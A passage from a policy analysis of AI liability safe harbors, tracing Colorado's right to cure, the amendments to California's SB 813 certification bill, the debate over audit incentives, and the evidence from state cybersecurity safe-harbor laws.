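However, repairing software may do little for the people it has already rejected. In July 2026, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, made this argument to Colorado's attorney general about the state's new right to cure. By the time a company fixes its mistake, they wrote in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), someone else probably has the job or the apartment. They wanted rules saying that a cure will seldom be possible.

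Their examples fit the old act better than the new one, under which the usual cure is a late notice. But a late notice is only a partial cure, because an applicant who learns about the software after the employer has filled the job can't correct wrong data in time.

The three groups also asked the attorney general to set an end date for the right to cure, calling it an "unlimited get-out-regulation-free card." That was an exaggeration, since the act already ends the right in 2030. Their other requests included risk assessments before companies start using a system and a definition of "adverse outcome" based on how the consumer sees the result. They did not discuss a framework defense, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for one the same day.

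The groups' point about lost jobs applies equally to the 2024 defense. Colorado's act did not define a cure, so the employer might have satisfied a court by repairing its tool and reconsidering the people it had rejected, even if it had no jobs left to offer them. Connecticut's 2025 bill came closer to meeting the objection because it required evidence that the company had mitigated any harm.

### Federal edits to a state defense

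Colorado's 2024 act referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework. This partly addresses Consumer Reports' worry about a fixed standard, because a company relying on the defense would have to keep up with NIST's revisions. But it also lets a federal agency change the conditions of a state defense without a vote by the state legislature.

As of August 2026, NIST was still revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to the framework's web page, the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The issue does not come up in the Connecticut statement or the Colorado letter, and the letter predates the plan.

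These edits might not weaken the framework's advice on biased software. The 2023 version recommends diversity in the teams that manage AI risk and, separately, that companies evaluate their systems for fairness and bias. NIST could delete the first recommendation and keep the second. If it deleted both, a company could satisfy the NIST part of Colorado's defense without testing for bias, though it would apparently still need to comply with ISO/IEC 42001.

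The federal edits would not have changed Colorado's definition of discrimination or its duty of care, so they could have made the defense easier to obtain without making discrimination lawful. The act required alternative frameworks to be at least as strict as its own rules but set no such condition for NIST's framework. A legislature could avoid the problem by naming a dated version of the framework and letting the attorney general decide whether to adopt later ones.

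## Do safe harbors make companies more careful? The dispute over California's SB 813

In Connecticut, CDT had asked for independent auditors so that companies would not judge themselves. California's SB 813 included outside assessment from the start. In March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney proposed that state-approved private organizations examine AI products and certify those that met their standards. A certificate would have protected the company in court. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, after legislators had removed nearly all of the legal protection.

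### How the protection shrank

The 2025 bill called the certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). The attorney general would designate one or more of them for three years at a time, after judging each applicant's plan for testing AI. The MROs would certify products whose developers had used "heightened care." The bill did not define this term, but the wording suggests more than the reasonable care that negligence law requires.

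A defendant sued over an injury or property damage could plead as an affirmative defense that an MRO had certified the product at the time. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct. The defense protected companies that used the product as well as the one that made it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), in *SB 813 (McNerney)*, called the result "near total immunity."

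A company could use Colorado's 2024 defense only against the attorney general, and only if it had found and cured its own violation. SB 813's first version would have defeated suits by injured people, without requiring the defendant to find or fix anything. But it was narrower in that it covered only injury and property damage, so older applicants rejected by a biased screening tool could probably still have sued for discrimination.

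McNerney agreed to weaken the bill when the committee heard it on April 29, 2025. A certificate would now create a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care, and deployers would get no protection. An injured person could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption." Anyone suing for negligence already has to bring evidence of carelessness, so this condition would not be hard to meet. A court might have required more, but as worded the presumption would have changed little. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that it could make court proceedings more complex, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Trade groups had hoped that safe harbors in other states would make proceedings simpler.

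The Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 23, and it did not move again that year. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects every version of the bill, shows that McNerney deleted the presumption in amendments dated January 5, 2026. The new text did not specify what effect a certificate would have in court. It also renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and required a new state commission to designate them. The Senate passed this version 31–7 later that month.

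In July, an Assembly committee restored a legal effect to the bill, though a much weaker one, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). In a suit alleging that AI caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a state-published standard would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." This clause stayed in the bill with small changes.

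| Version | Effect in a lawsuit | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Affirmative defense to injury and property claims | Any defendant |
| May 1, 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Developer only |
| January 5, 2026 | None stated | Nobody |
| July 2, 2026, and the signed law | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | Probably either side |

The final clause may not change much. The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, had told the Judiciary Committee in 2025 that courts can already consider whether a company met industry standards, and the clause nearly writes that view into law. An injured person may also be able to use the clause, for instance by showing that a company commissioned an audit and then ignored the findings.

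The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission and gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for IVOs, so the first designated IVO may be more than a year away.

### Strict certifiers or lenient ones?

Certification under SB 813 was always voluntary. A developer that lets outsiders inspect its product has to pay for the inspection and may not like the results, so supporters wanted to offer it less risk from lawsuits in return. In the findings of the 2025 text, McNerney called legal safeguards "effective means to incentivize responsible AI development" and promised "a race to the top for transparency and safety." A certified developer would accept a stricter standard than a court would apply, and independent experts would update that standard as the technology changed.

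The Judiciary Committee expected certificates to make companies less careful. It predicted a "check-the-box" approach, in which a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new risks or do more than the certifier required.

In its main example, a developer gets self-driving software certified and sells it to a company with a fleet of cars. The fleet company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on public streets anyway, and a pedestrian dies. Under the March 2025 text, the pedestrian's family could not have held either company liable. The bill's only penalty was that the certifier could lose its designation.

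The committee added that deployers would avoid examining certified products so that nobody could later show they had caused harm intentionally. This is hard to reconcile with the example, in which the fleet company knew about the problems and the defense protected it anyway. If knowing about a fault does not amount to intent, a company gains nothing by staying ignorant. Still, a lawyer who was unsure whether a judge would treat that knowledge as intent might advise a client not to examine the product.

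The April amendments addressed much of the problem in this example. Under them, the fleet company would have had no protection, and the family could have used evidence of the software's faults to rebut the presumption in the developer's favor.

The committee also predicted a "race to the bottom" among certifiers, who would lower their standards to attract paying clients. The bill gave certifiers some reason to be strict, because the attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if a product it had certified caused significant harm. But the attorney general could not change a certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry.

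Whether certifiers compete to be strict or lenient depends on what developers want from a certificate. A developer that hopes to impress hospitals or insurers has a reason to choose a certifier known for strictness. One that mainly wants protection in court would choose the most lenient certifier, because every MRO's certificate carried the same legal defense. That defense might have brought more developers into the system, but it also gave them less reason to choose a strict certifier.

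At first there might have been little competition of either kind. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to become MROs. It therefore stood to issue certificates that were valuable partly because of a defense in its own bill. Fathom would not necessarily have been lenient, and it kept supporting SB 813 after the defense and the presumption were removed. By then it was arguing that verified companies would "gain a market advantage over competitors."

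The signed law lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses but forbids payment that depends on the result. A company can still switch to a more lenient IVO the following year.

### Why both camps opposed the 2025 bill

The advocacy groups TechEquity, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy told the Judiciary Committee in a joint letter that the defense would let a developer "recklessly cut corners" and rush unsafe products to market. They gave the hypothetical example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability even if the attorney general had already taken steps to remove the certifier's designation. The groups asked McNerney to delete the defense and said the best option was to regulate AI developers like makers of other dangerous products.

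The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the defense was unnecessary if an MRO set good standards, because a company could already cite them in court as evidence of care, and harmful if the standards were poor, because injured people should not lose their rights over them. This is a strong argument against the defense, but without it a developer would need another reason to volunteer for certification. The Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough.

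The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the same bill, but the passages the committee quoted from them do not criticize the shield. The Chamber said that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise and that the state should choose a regulator that had it. It asked what "significant harm" and "heightened care" meant, and it objected to excluding industry from the MROs. TechNet also thought industry would have too little say. It wanted California to rely on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, one of the two publishers of ISO/IEC 42001.

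Four months earlier, TechNet had joined the request for a Colorado rule that would treat compliant companies as having been careful. SB 813 also offered a defense against claims by injured people, but TechNet still opposed it, apparently because legal protection did not make up for standards that the industry had little part in writing. In January 2026, when the bill no longer included the presumption, TechNet complained that it "lacks clear incentives," possibly referring to the missing legal protection.

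Both sides agreed that the criteria for choosing MROs were too vague. The Chamber wanted objective tests in place of phrases like "acceptable mitigation of risk." The advocacy groups worried that the attorney general would have to designate at least one MRO even if no applicant deserved it. They also doubted that anyone except perhaps Fathom could qualify.

By July 2026 the three advocacy groups and the Consumer Attorneys no longer appeared on the Assembly committee's list of opponents, and Oakland Privacy was among the supporters. TechNet was still opposed, and the Chamber was opposed unless legislators amended the bill. These positions are roughly consistent with the groups' earlier letters, since McNerney had removed the shield but still planned to have California write its own standards.

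### Audits that companies may feel they have to buy

The Senate's analysis for the final vote listed one opponent, the Business Software Alliance (BSA). In a letter dated August 25, BSA (2026) welcomed the previous day's amendments, which removed the commission and its standards and stated that no company has to hire an IVO. But it objected to the clause on lawsuits, arguing that if the law directs courts to consider audits, companies may feel "substantial practical pressure" to obtain them defensively.

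Suppose a chatbot harms a user and its developer never had it audited. The user's lawyer could point out that two competitors had audits under a standard the state had identified. Audits are voluntary under the law, but the developer would still have to explain to a jury why it skipped one. After a few cases like this, lawyers might advise every developer to buy an audit.

BSA asked legislators to add that a missing audit, a decision not to hire an IVO, or a failure to follow an identified standard "may not independently be used to establish negligence, fault, or liability." The signed law only partly does this. It says the act itself does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard," but has no similar rule about missing audits. Even BSA's wording would have let an injured person cite the missing audit alongside other evidence.

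BSA also pointed out that the law gives weight to audits done under "identified" standards without saying who identifies them or how. The criticism is fair because a judge may not know which audits count. But the problem got worse when legislators removed the commission that would have published the standards, a change BSA had welcomed.

A supporter of the incentive argument could see the pressure as a success, since it may lead developers to get audits without taking away anyone's right to sue. Miranda Bogen of CDT told CIO Dive in September 2026 that the law was a first step toward "more required or expected audits." OpenAI, a BSA member, called California's new laws a step in the right direction, though it would prefer a federal requirement.

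The pressure will help only if the audits are good. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing business "virtually non-existent" in a letter about AB 1405, a companion bill. AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

### The record of cybersecurity safe harbors

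McNerney and the Judiciary Committee disagreed about how companies respond to legal protection, and neither cited a study measuring this. The closest precedent is in data security, where states have offered companies a similar bargain since 2018.

Ohio was the first state to offer companies a cybersecurity safe harbor. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe Harbor Requirements* (2023), a company must create, maintain and comply with a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. One option is NIST's cybersecurity framework, which is separate from its AI framework. A company that qualifies has an affirmative defense if it is sued over a data breach. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2021), the defense bars tort claims, such as negligence, that blame the breach on inadequate security. The defense, like the one in SB 813's first version, can therefore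 be used against lawsuits brought by victims.

In 2021, Utah and Connecticut passed laws based on Ohio's. Utah's is looser, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains, because a company can design its own reasonable program and only has to "reasonably" comply with it. By October 2025, six states had such laws, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025). Troutman Pepper (2024), another law firm, reports that West Virginia's governor vetoed a bill offering a similar defense in 2024.

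No study seems to have measured how many companies have used these defenses or whether the defenses improved security. *Defining "Reasonable" Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) describes Ohio's law, but its survey covered organizations in Indiana, so the results can't show the law's effects.

Companies that use the defense are hard to count because they invoke it only after a breach and a lawsuit. One legal database's entry for this section of the Ohio Revised Code lists two related decisions, both from 2025. But such a list would miss suits that settled and suits that lawyers never filed because the defense looked too strong.

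Lawyers had doubted the value of Ohio's defense from the start. BakerHostetler's *Ohio Law Offers Safe Harbor to Companies Meeting Cyber Standards* noted that breaches usually affect people in several states, so plaintiffs can often sue outside Ohio. They can also sue for breach of contract, which the defense does not cover. Another law firm's alert, *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, warned that a company might struggle to prove it conformed to a framework with no standard certification process, a problem that SB 813's certificates would have avoided.

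*As States Offer Data Breach 'Safe Harbors,' Not All Companies Are Receptive* (Dissent, 2021) summarizes a news report in which lawyers said some companies might also ignore the offer because the work is burdensome. Companies that already followed NIST's framework or health privacy rules would have little extra to do. A safe harbor could therefore attract many careful companies without making any company more careful. Comparing the security of companies that use the defense with that of companies that don't would also be misleading, since those that use it were probably more careful to begin with.

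Murciano-Goroff (2019) used a better method to study a different law, California's 2002 requirement that companies disclose data breaches. He collected data on when 213,810 companies updated their web server software, then compared companies the law covered with companies it didn't, before and after it passed. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach, so software age is a useful sign of how careful a company is. Researchers could make the same comparison for Ohio companies before and after 2018.

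Research on disclosure laws gives some reason to doubt that a plausible legal incentive will necessarily work. Vaaler (2024) concluded that state breach notification laws had apparently failed to meet their goals, perhaps because standards were inconsistent and too little information reached the public. Legislators had presumably expected customers to leave companies that disclosed breaches, but *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no evidence of the expected fall in revenue. These laws expose companies to a loss, while a safe harbor offers relief from one, so the findings don't transfer directly. But both approaches depend on the size of the loss, and a company that doesn't expect to lose a lawsuit has little reason to pay for a defense.

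*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and cyberattacks, recommends that governments first create the threat of lawsuits by letting breach victims sue companies that failed to follow reasonable security practices and by defining negligent security in statute. A safe harbor would be worth more to companies under such a law than where victims rarely win. People injured by AI products in California can already sue for negligence, and a single death can lead to a large claim. SB 813's original defense would therefore probably have given developers a stronger reason to seek certification than Ohio's law gives companies to adopt a security framework, but injured people would also have lost more.
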